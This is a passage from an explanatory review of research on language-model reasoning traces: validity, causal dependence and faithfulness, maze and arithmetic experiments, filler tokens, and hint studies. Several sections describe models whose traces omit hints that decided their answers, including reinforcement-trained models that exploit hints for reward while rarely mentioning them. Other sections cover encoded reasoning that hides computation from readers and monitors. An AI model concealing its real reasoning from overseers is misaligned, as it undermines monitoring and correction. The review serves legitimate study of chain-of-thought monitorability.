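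Conversely, if one of the boxes is a pencil short, the original trace is still valid, but its first step is not true of the actual pencils.

Most problems do not come with a checking program. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a rubric to grade a trace from 1 to 5 on whether its steps are factually correct and grounded in the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of grading as weaker evidence than a mechanical check, such as redoing the arithmetic or rerunning the tools reported in the trace.

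### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Suppose someone changes the 24 in the original trace to 20 and has the model continue from there. If the model answers 15, its answer depends on that number, and it has subtracted 5 from it, as the ordinary reading suggests.

If the model still answers 19, it may not have used the number, because it already had the answer or worked it out separately. Or it may have noticed that 4 × 6 is not 20 and corrected the error. In the second case the model was using the trace, and the test wrongly suggests that it wasn't. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this as the main limitation of its own estimates.

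A model may repair an error in its trace visibly, by writing "wait, that should be 24", but models also recover without mentioning the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in the traces of three models of that time and found that all three recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. If the models had ignored the altered numbers, the size of the error should have made no difference, so at least some of the recoveries were probably repairs.

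Other tests replace the whole trace. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare p, the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, with p₀, the probability of the same answer when they tell the model to write no trace:

```
necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)
```

A score near 0 means removing the trace makes little difference, and a score near 1 means the answer becomes far less probable without it. The scores are easy to misread because the formula compares logarithms, so a small drop in probability can score almost as high as a large one. If removing the trace lowers the probability of "19" from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.84. If it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 0.83, although the model would still nearly always get the answer without the trace. Liu and colleagues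 track how a model's scores change as they train it further, rather than relying on single scores.

A second test replaces the trace with an equally long one about an unrelated task. If the answer becomes improbable without a trace but stays probable after the unrelated one, it depended on the presence of extra text and not on its content.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure the importance of single steps without altering the trace. They had small language models continue 50 times from each point in a trace and measured the share of continuations that reached the original answer. A step's importance is how much that share changes when the step is added. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup did not change the share. A later, very similar sentence about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised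 it from about 52% to about 94%.

Language models that judged importance from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues also trained a judge for the task. Training made it considerably better on traces that ended in wrong answers, but it remained poor on those that ended in right ones.

A step can score low in this test even if the model uses it. A model that nearly always writes "4 × 6 = 24" will reach 19 about as often when it continues from just before that line as from just after it, since it will write the line anyway. The line then scores close to 0, even if changing the 24 to 20 would change the answer to 15.

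### An influence the trace omits

Suppose the prompt also contains "My brother thinks the answer is 19." The model writes the original trace and answers 19. A tester then changes the brother's guess to 21. The model writes "4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 5 = 21", answers 21 and does not mention the brother. The guess evidently affected the answer, and it probably determined the first one too. If so, the first trace was true and valid but unfaithful.

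An unfaithful trace can still contribute to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument that an unmentioned hint may affect the answer through the trace. In the second run, the brother's guess may have led the model to write 26, and the 26 may have led it to answer 21. If changing the 26 to 24 makes the model answer 19, the answer depends on the trace even though the trace omits the hint.

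A trace can also be faithful when the answer doesn't depend on it. A model might write "I remember this puzzle, and the answer is 19." If the model did recall the answer from memory, the trace is faithful, but deleting it might not change the answer.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to include only the causally important factors and how they are related, not every internal calculation. Even so, hint tests can detect only the influences that researchers thought to vary. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they cannot fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning.

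### Words that work as a private code

Suppose the trace is "There were clearly more than 5 pencils, and the teacher has fewer now", and the model answers 19. Both claims follow from the problem, but neither explains the 19. Now suppose training has led this model to use "clearly" to record the number 24. The answer then depends on the trace, but a reader cannot tell how. Replacing "clearly" with "obviously" would preserve the meaning for the reader but remove the model's record of the 24.

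Liu and colleagues call this encoded reasoning, and they test for it by having another model reword the trace and checking whether the original answer becomes less probable. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, explains that encoded reasoning is possible because a model continues from the tokens it has generated, while people read the text that software produces from those tokens. The model need not use the tokens for what the words mean in English.

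Emmons and colleagues define legibility differently, as whether a person can read and follow the trace. A language model grades this from 0 to 4 and separately grades coverage, or whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. The "clearly" trace would score high on legibility but low on coverage, because the multiplication is missing. A complete derivation with a code hidden in its wording could score high on both. In their tests, five models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. These results show that people could follow the traces, but not that the models used the words in their ordinary sense.

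The pencil traces differ as follows. A question mark means that the information given does not settle the matter.

```
trace                                  true  valid  dependent  faithful  legible
4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19                yes   yes    ?          ?         ?
4 × 6 = 24, 6 − 1 = 5, 24 − 5 = 19     yes   no     ?          ?         ?
4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 5 = 19                no    no     ?          ?         ?
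24 edited to 20, answer 15             no    no     yes        ?         yes
24 edited to 20, answer 19             no    no     ?          ?         ?
correct steps, hint decided            yes   yes    ?          no        ?
"clearly" records the 24               yes   yes    yes        no        no
```

The first three rows have question marks in the same places because reading a trace can show only whether it is true and valid, while the other three properties concern what the model did with it.

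### Why useful text need not be a derivation

Each run of a language model passes through a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike and colleagues argue that this limits how many successive steps the model can carry out in a run. Writing a trace gives the model more runs, one for each token, and a place to keep intermediate results.

Neither benefit requires a valid argument. A garbled trace such as "boxes 24 so pencils minus" still contains the 24, and a later run can subtract 5 from it. Puduppully and colleagues found that small models trained on partly scrambled traces were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean ones, although none of their traces passed the checker.

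A model may also write a derivation it does not use. Its training data contains many worked examples in which "4 × 6 = 24" comes before the answer, so it may write that line even when a single run is enough to produce 19. Rewarding correct answers does little to remove such lines, since an unused derivation doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Which properties a reader needs

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel ensures that a trace in a formal language is valid, and that its steps are true if the premises are true and the rules are sound. The checker has no access to the process that produced the proof, so passing the check is no evidence of causal dependence, faithfulness or legibility.

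Someone who only wants to trust the answer doesn't need those three. If the problem is accurate, and the trace is valid and ends with the model's answer, that answer is right. A teacher has to be able to follow "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19" to check it, but once she has, she can rely on the 19 even if the model copied it from the brother's guess instead of using the trace.

To correct a model, we need to know whether an error in its trace caused the wrong answer. If a model answers 21 and its trace contains "4 × 6 = 26", a validity check will find the bad step, but that step explains the wrong answer only if the answer depends on it. If a hint decided the answer instead, teaching the model multiplication will not help. Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a sign while its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted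 the trace would look for the wrong fault.

To learn how the model works, a reader needs faithfulness and legibility, and also causal dependence if the trace is supposed to be part of the mechanism. Validity is unnecessary, because if the model reasoned badly, the reader wants the trace to show it. Correct answers are a poor guide to whether a trace is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step and answer depended on earlier steps that its content did not call for, and found only a weak or inconsistent link between this hidden dependence and wrong answers. The measure takes the prompt as given, so it would miss the brother's hint.

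Many researchers rely on reasoning traces being faithful without testing whether they are. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on reasoning traces. It labeled 217 of them as treating the trace as an account of a model's reasoning and basing a method or safety claim on it. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did this.

The assumption may also become less safe as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats a trace's necessity, readability and faithfulness as separate conditions for monitoring a model. It cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks without writing any trace. On those tasks, a trace could be readable and correct in every step even if the model didn't need it.

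## Experiments with traces a program can check

R1's traces can run to pages of English, which are hard to check, and two readers may disagree about what a sentence in them means. Some researchers therefore train small models on narrow problems for which one program can write correct traces and another can check whatever the model writes. They can also train models on wrong traces and see whether the answers get worse. Two such studies, one on mazes and one on school arithmetic, found that models can reach the right answer after an invalid trace. Their results differ on whether traces from other problems help a model.

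### Searching a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells were walls. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a search algorithm from 1968.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h. In these mazes, h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* next explores the cell with the smallest total, adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list and moves the cell to a closed list. Because h never overestimates the remaining steps, the path A* has found when it closes the goal is a shortest one.

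In this tiny maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
y = 1     #  .  .  G
y = 0     .  S  #  .

x =       0  1  2  3
```

In the notation of the training traces, a `create` line adds a cell to the open list and a `close` line explores it. Each line gives x, y, g and h, with a "c" in front of the two costs:

```
1.  create 1 0 c0 c3     the start
2.  close  1 0 c0 c3
3.  create 0 0 c1 c4     total 5
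4.  create 1 1 c1 c2     total 3
5.  close  1 1 c1 c2     the smaller total goes first
6.  create 2 1 c2 c1
7.  close  2 1 c2 c1
8.  create 3 1 c3 c0     the goal
9.  close  3 1 c3 c0
```

The path is up, right, right.

The checking program reads a model's trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that is not in the open list. If line 5 were `close 2 1 c2 c1`, the trace would fail because that cell would not yet be in the open list. The trace must also close the goal, and the path it implies must match the model's answer.

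The models had the design of Qwen2.5, a small language model, but started from random parameters and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, so they had no earlier training on English. One model learned from 500,000 mazes produced by Wilson's algorithm, which creates mazes without loops. Another learned from 500,000 mazes that can contain loops, with walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid.

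The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The scattered-wall model solved 56.2% of new scattered-wall mazes, and 81.1% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. So even models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but received the A* trace of a different maze, with different walls, a different start and a different goal. They trained new models on these swapped traces, and trained another on Wilson mazes and paths with no traces at all. They tested the models on five kinds of maze. Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, like Wilson mazes, while "drunkard" mazes are cave-like spaces that a random walk carves out. The numbers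 are percentages of mazes solved:

```
training mazes and traces     Wilson  Kruskal   DFS   drunkard  scattered
Wilson, no traces              10.0      6.9     0.0      0.1       0.0
Wilson, correct traces         79.9     83.2    54.0      0.0       0.0
Wilson, swapped traces         83.3     85.0    52.6     11.7       0.2
scattered, correct traces      40.8     44.6    19.9     62.1      56.2
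scattered, swapped traces      45.8     51.0    29.0     95.4      89.1
```

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Typically, they first closed a cell other than the start, or walked into a wall. But on Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than correct traces did. On the two kinds of maze with loops, the scattered-wall model did far better with swapped traces than with correct ones.

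These results held when the researchers started the scattered-wall models from different random parameters and when they shuffled the traces differently. However, they report no scattered-wall model trained without traces, so it is unclear how much of the 89.1% is due to the swapped traces.

Among models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes, those given a mixture of correct and swapped traces were less accurate than those given only one kind. Accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces have to be consistent but not necessarily correct. A model trained only on wrong traces can learn to ignore their information about the maze, but a model trained on a mixture cannot separate the reliable traces from the unreliable ones.

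### Harder mazes and longer traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether a model that had learned to imitate A* could continue the imitation on harder mazes. They trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes for which A* needed between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens:

```
length of A* trace         mazes solved    valid traces among solved
under 1,000                   72.8%                93.2%
1,000 to 3,500                67.8%                87.9%
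3,500 to 4,000                35.0%                61.7%
4,000 to 4,500                16.2%                51.8%
```

They conclude that the model had learned the style of A* without its underlying mechanisms. The table doesn't fully support this, because a single wrong line makes a trace invalid. At five tokens per line, a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 lines. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.92% of its lines right would write a valid trace only about half the time.

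Longer traces seem to be only part of the explanation. The same rough calculation, using the middle of each range, gives about 3 wrong lines in 10,000 on mazes in the training range, and 6 to 8 on easier or harder ones. So the model was less reliable outside its training range, though it still imitated A* closely on the mazes it solved.

Valmeekam and colleagues defend their strict standard because earlier studies had scored only parts of traces, and they wanted a guarantee about the whole trace. The standard is a fair way to test whether a correct path requires a valid trace, but a poor measure of how much of A* a model has learned, since a trace with one bad line fails the same way as a trace for a different maze. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking traces step by step, and mention PRM800K, a large collection of labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems.

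A longer trace does not always mean that a model is working harder on a difficult problem, though people often take it as a sign of that. On new Wilson mazes, the lengths of the Wilson model's traces ranked the mazes in almost the same order as the lengths of A*'s traces, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On scattered-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves easily. The model solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

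### Rewards for correct paths

Valmeekam and colleagues next trained their models by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1, on 10,000 further mazes:

```
                                      before              after
                                 solved   valid      solved   valid
Wilson, correct traces            79.9     97.1       89.6     98.2
Wilson, swapped traces            83.3      0.0       99.5      0.0
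scattered, correct traces         56.2     81.1       89.1     43.4
scattered, swapped traces         89.1      0.0       98.5      0.0
```

Each row gives results on the kind of maze used in training, with validity as a percentage of the solved mazes. All four models solved more mazes, but validity fell by almost half in the scattered-wall model with correct traces.

That fall reflects a loss of some of the model's ability to follow A*, even as it got better at finding paths. If the model had only made more errors on harder mazes it had started to solve, the share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace would not have fallen, but it fell from about 46% to 39%. The Wilson model lost none of this ability, so rewarding correct answers does not always make traces less valid, but it does not keep them valid either.

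The initial validity of the scattered-wall model's traces is slightly uncertain. For a second training run, Valmeekam and colleagues report validity of only 42.6% on Wilson mazes, against 89.0% in the first run. In all five kinds of maze, the second run's validity is just below its accuracy. This suggests that they may have reported valid traces as a share of all mazes instead of solved ones. If so, more than 90% of the solved mazes had valid traces.

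### Manatees in a salt marsh

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar study with iGSM, a collection of artificial school problems that Tian Ye and colleagues created to study how models learn to reason. A program generates each problem from a network of quantities, so it can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 is 16.

One problem states that each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. The number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The problem also mentions some walruses, which have no bearing on the question of how many organs a salt marsh has. The correct trace, without its English wording, is:

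```
w = 18                        ilea per manatee
A = 3 + w = 21                manatees per salt marsh
Q = A = 21                    salivary glands per manatee
m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16      organs per manatee
z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14      organs per salt marsh
```

Suppose a model writes `m = A + w = 21 + 18 = 16` in the fourth line. The value and the final answer are both right, but the line adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which is not a valid way to count a manatee's organs. The checking program rejects the line because organs per manatee should be calculated from Q and w, whatever their values.

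A critic could defend this line because the problem says that Q equals A, so Q can be replaced with A, as in ordinary algebra. The checker is therefore stricter than the earlier definition of trace validity, which only requires a step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Other rejected steps can't be defended this way. In one problem, the number of thalami in each stork was 7 more than the number of organs in each owl. The model instead added 7 to the number of cells in each owl, and got the right value only because both numbers were 0.

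Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, using about 51 million new problems that needed at most 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained only necessary steps. They then tested a model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

```
operations needed                         15       20       23
correct answers                        4,047    3,410    2,376
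correct answers with invalid traces       20      256      750
share of correct answers                0.5%     7.5%    31.6%
```

Of the 750 invalid traces in the last column, 384 were readable on every line and had correct arithmetic, so the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Nearly all of these used a wrong quantity. In 234 cases the substitution left the value unchanged, as in the manatee example, and in 119 the wrong value was later multiplied by zero.

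Zero is unusually common in iGSM, partly because any product with a zero in it is zero. About 15% of the answers are 0. With ordinary numbers, more of the wrong steps would have led to wrong answers, so the 31.6% partly reflects the design of the problems.

The link between validity and correctness also remained strong on the hardest problems. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. (A valid trace can end in a wrong answer because the checker doesn't consider which operation combines the quantities. One model used the right counts of animals and bones but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard.) Checking the trace would therefore help a great deal in judging whether to trust the answer, but a right answer was much weaker evidence of a valid trace than on easier problems.

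Ye and colleagues had reported that their models gave a correct answer with a valid trace 76.8% of the time at 23 operations, compared with Puduppully and colleagues' 39.7%. Puduppully and colleagues doubled the length of training but still reached only 41.3%. A stronger model might show a smaller gap between answers and traces, although the share of correct answers that had valid traces stayed between 68% and 71% across their three training runs.

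### Scrambled beginnings

Puduppully and colleagues next damaged the training traces. In some models' training data, they put the words and symbols of the first few sentences of each trace in random order and left the rest intact. Other models learned from traces that belonged to different problems, or from answers alone. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

```
                                      operations needed
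training traces               up to 15     15       20       23
correct                         100.0     98.8     83.3     58.0
first 10% scrambled              99.9     98.5     83.9     60.1
first 30% scrambled              98.6     74.9     43.5     27.8
all scrambled                    66.6      4.8      1.8      1.2
swapped                          81.7     19.9     16.5     17.4
none                             87.6     24.7     18.0     17.7
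```

None of the models with scrambled or swapped traces wrote a trace that passed the check. Even so, scrambling the first tenth of the sentences barely hurt performance, and a model with 30% of the sentences scrambled did much better on 15-operation problems than a model without traces.

The scrambled text was still useful because it contained results. One model wrote a jumble of supermarket names, equals signs and numbers, followed by a readable sentence that ended with `T = B = 13`. No readable text had defined B, but 13 was the correct value for the quantity the sentence needed. A later sentence took another correct value, 22, from the jumble. In a different problem, the model took 5 from the jumble when it needed 19 and got the wrong answer. The model appears to use such a trace to store intermediate results, although a person could not follow it as a derivation.

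### Asking a different question

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models left out irrelevant quantities, such as the walruses, and took this as evidence that the models planned which steps a question required. But their training traces had never contained an unnecessary step. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the model was not selective. For problems of 15 operations, only 40% of its traces contained no unnecessary quantities, and 38% of those problems had none to leave out.

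Another reason to doubt the evidence for planning was that every training question was about the last quantity in the network, which no other quantity depended on. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs in a salt marsh. A model could learn to compute quantities until it reached the last one, without using the question.

The researchers kept the text of each problem and changed only the question. If the new question is how many salivary glands each manatee has, for example, a model needs the first three lines of the manatee trace but not the last two. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were needed to answer the original question, although such quantities made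 up at most 28% of those the model could have added.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short traces alone do not establish planning. The unnecessary steps suggest that the model had partly learned a habit of computing toward the end of the network. But more than 90% of the correct answers to the new questions still came with no unnecessary steps, so the habit cannot fully explain the model's behavior. The model may have produced some of those traces by following the old path and stopping when it reached the quantity in the question, which would require less planning than choosing the steps in advance.

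### Why swapped traces help only in mazes

In Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. In iGSM, they lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 81.7% in the training range. On harder problems, models with swapped traces and models with no traces both scored little better than the 15% a program would get by always answering 0, while correct traces still helped a great deal. Giving each problem a swapped trace with the same number of operations as its correct one made almost no difference.

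Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made problems harder in different ways. An unfamiliar kind of maze has a different pattern of walls in a grid of the same size, while a harder iGSM problem needs more operations, each of which may depend on the one before. This difference may explain why swapped traces fail on hard arithmetic, but not why they help so much on familiar mazes.

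Earlier work on filler tokens offers a possible reason. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model to write a row of dots before its answer. One task, 3SUM, was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which leaves 0 when the carry is dropped. The model learned the task perfectly with dots but failed on longer lists without them.

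The dots contain no information, but the network computes a vector for each of them. One dot's vector can hold the sum of 01 and 10, another's the sum of 01 and 73, and so on for every pair. A later layer can then check whether a third item completes each sum. The network can compute the sums at the same time because none depends on another. It cannot spread calculations over the dots in this way when each one needs the result of the one before. Pfau and colleagues found that the model learned to use the dots only if its training included worked solutions that split the task into independent parts.

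A swapped trace may work like filler tokens, such as a long row of dots. It contains nothing true about the maze, but it gives the model thousands of extra vectors in which to compare different parts of the grid before it writes the path. This would help much less with iGSM problems, whose quantities depend on one another in chains. Under standard assumptions about the limits of such networks, filler tokens can't make it possible to solve path-finding problems of every size, but that result has little bearing on mazes no larger than 30 by 30 cells.

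The form of the answer may also matter. A path through a maze is a series of moves, and the model can use each move it has written to choose the next. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a model whose trace is useless has to produce it all at once.

It is also possible that the 10.0% for mazes without traces is unusually low. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

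```
training traces       Wilson    DFS    drunkard
none                   99.7    78.2      61.5
correct               100.0    99.3      53.4
swapped                98.0    76.6      38.1
```

They regard these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, since the model had solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. But the model trained on paths alone is the better comparison, and swapped traces did slightly worse than that on Wilson and DFS mazes and much worse on drunkard mazes. This is closer to the pattern in iGSM. (The researchers note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, and needed only to learn the format of the answer.)

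Swapped traces might therefore help mainly when a model is struggling to learn a task at all. Even a trace from the wrong maze lists hundreds of neighboring cells with their coordinates, which could teach a model trained from scratch how the grid is laid out. Neither study separates this effect from the benefit of extra computation. A further experiment could train the small maze models with rows of dots as long as the A* traces. If the dots helped as much as the swapped traces, learning the grid's layout would not explain the benefit.

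### Models that already know a language

The small models in these studies learned one task from artificial text, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to the largest language models. A model trained on millions of ordinary explanations may use the words in its trace differently. Subbarao Kambhampati co-wrote both studies and the position paper against describing traces as thought, so evidence from other groups is particularly useful.

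In another study from his group, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned language models with one to two billion parameters to answer questions about short texts. In one example, Morus Hasratyan has several jobs, including one at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university. A correct trace contains the relation between the two periods ("during") and the sentence about the museum.

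Bhambri and colleagues found that training on incorrect traces did not consistently reduce accuracy. One model trained this way wrote that the relation was "overlap", quoted a sentence about a job at an air force college in 1959, and then correctly answered that the man worked for the museum. They also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. That figure is hard to interpret alone because it could also be low if the models seldom wrote a correct trace. The questions need only one or two steps, so the models may have had little use for a trace.

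The same study asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. Fine-tuning on R1's long traces produced the most accurate models, but the raters found those traces the hardest to interpret, scoring them 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested whether models benefit from the content of a trace or only from its length. Wang and Reid had 25 language models answer the same questions many times, then paired short and long traces that followed the same plan. On a set of mathematics problems, the longer trace made essentially no difference to accuracy for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but raised it by about 2 percentage points for five smaller models trained to imitate R1. Where longer traces did help, the additional text tended to check the work rather than repeat it.

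In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a short correct trace for a school mathematics problem, sometimes padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a detailed trace about as long as the padded one than with the padded trace itself. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one reduced accuracy by 5 to 20 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the models did worse with a trace containing a wrong step than with no trace.

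These models were evidently using the content of the supplied traces, unlike the maze models with swapped traces. The difference probably comes from training. In ordinary text, the steps before an answer are usually related to it, so a model can predict better by using them. When every trace belongs to another maze, a model gains nothing from its content. But in Wang and Reid's second experiment, another model had written the traces from correct solutions, so the results do not show that models' own traces are valid. Wording the same steps in more detail also helped a little in many of Wang and Reid's tests, which a simple contrast between content and length does not explain.

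Their results with irrelevant text do not rule out hidden computation in larger models either. When Pfau and colleagues wrote in 2024, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that some of the largest models now benefit on problems that require several steps. The filler may be only dots or a sequence such as "1 2 3 4 5", so a reader of the trace would see none of those steps, but the researchers could recover at least some intermediate results from the model's activations at those positions.

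## Written reasoning in large language models

No existing program can check R1's English reasoning the way a program can check an A* trace. Researchers who study traces in ordinary language therefore usually change part of the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer.

### Hints that traces leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

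Yanda Chen and colleagues took the first approach in 2025, adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

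*Lie to Me*, by Richard Young, repeats the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with hints pointing to X, a wrong option that Young had picked at random. He counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer and the new answer was X. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint:

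```
hint                                           answers moved    acknowledged
someone broke into the answer key: X               3,232           79.4%
the automated grader expects X                     2,829           77.7%
tags around the question give X as the key         1,531           69.9%
a Stanford professor believes it is X              2,034           53.9%
the model chose X in an earlier conversation         650           35.5%
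options reordered so that X comes first              186         not scored
```

The overall rate for the first five hints was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young worded several hints more explicitly than Chen and colleagues had, so the increase doesn't mean that R1's traces had become more faithful.

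The last row is a rough check on the method. Reordering the options adds no text for a model to follow, yet 186 answers moved to X, some perhaps only because any change to a prompt can change an answer. If 186 of the 650 cases in the row above were also accidents, over a quarter of those traces had no influence to report, and the rate for the others could be about 50%.

The choice of judge matters even more. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rates were 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with the same search backed up by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% with the search and panel and 53.9% with Sonnet. If a trace reads "the professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out" and then derives C, the keyword search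 counts this as an acknowledgment of the hint. Sonnet had to judge whether the trace depended on the hint, and could reasonably conclude that it did not. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models when scored by the search and panel, but seventh when scored by Sonnet.

A percentage for one model therefore means little without the standard used to calculate it. But even under the most lenient method, there were 1,791 cases in which a hint apparently decided the answer and the trace did not acknowledge it.

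Young also reports that a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their final answers. A plainer explanation is that final answers are short and the question did not ask what had influenced the model.

### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) changed the reasoning trace one sentence at a time, rather than changing the prompt as hint experiments do. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

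To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, where it was free to write something else. From the second group they kept only continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original. This avoids a weakness of the simpler test by Du and colleagues, in which a sentence scores close to 0 if the model would have written it anyway. The score compares the two sets of answers:

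```
importance = D_KL( answers without the sentence || answers with it )
```

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions, and it grows as they differ. If 90% of continuations reach 19 with the sentence and 40% without it, and the rest reach 20, the score is about 0.75.

Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, makes calculations look most important instead. But an earlier sentence may already have determined what the model will calculate.

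In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first takes a shortcut, reasoning that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them should make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written in binary as 110, without a leading zero. While the model follows the shortcut, the share of continuations that reach 19 falls. In sentence 13 of the trace, it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share rises sharply. It then gets 419,430, finds that this needs 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, rechecks the arithmetic and finally explains the leading zero. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

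Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated positively with those of the first method in 19 of the 20 traces, though the average correlation was only 0.20. In the base-16 trace, blocking attention to the sentence containing the decision to recheck the 20 strongly affected the much later sentences about the discrepancy.

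This is good evidence that the answers depended on the content of the traces, and in the base-16 case they depended on its ordinary meaning. However, the main analyses used a single model and problems chosen because it sometimes solved them and sometimes failed. A sentence can also score low because the model would reach the same answer by another route, a problem Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully addressed.

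### More steps than one run allows

A model may be unable to do some tasks without writing down its intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), based on the design of transformers. When a transformer processes a token, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for that token and earlier ones, so information cannot move back down through the layers. If the last layer works out an intermediate result, the first layer can start from that result only if the model has written it as a token. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each of which needs the one before, must therefore pass through the text.

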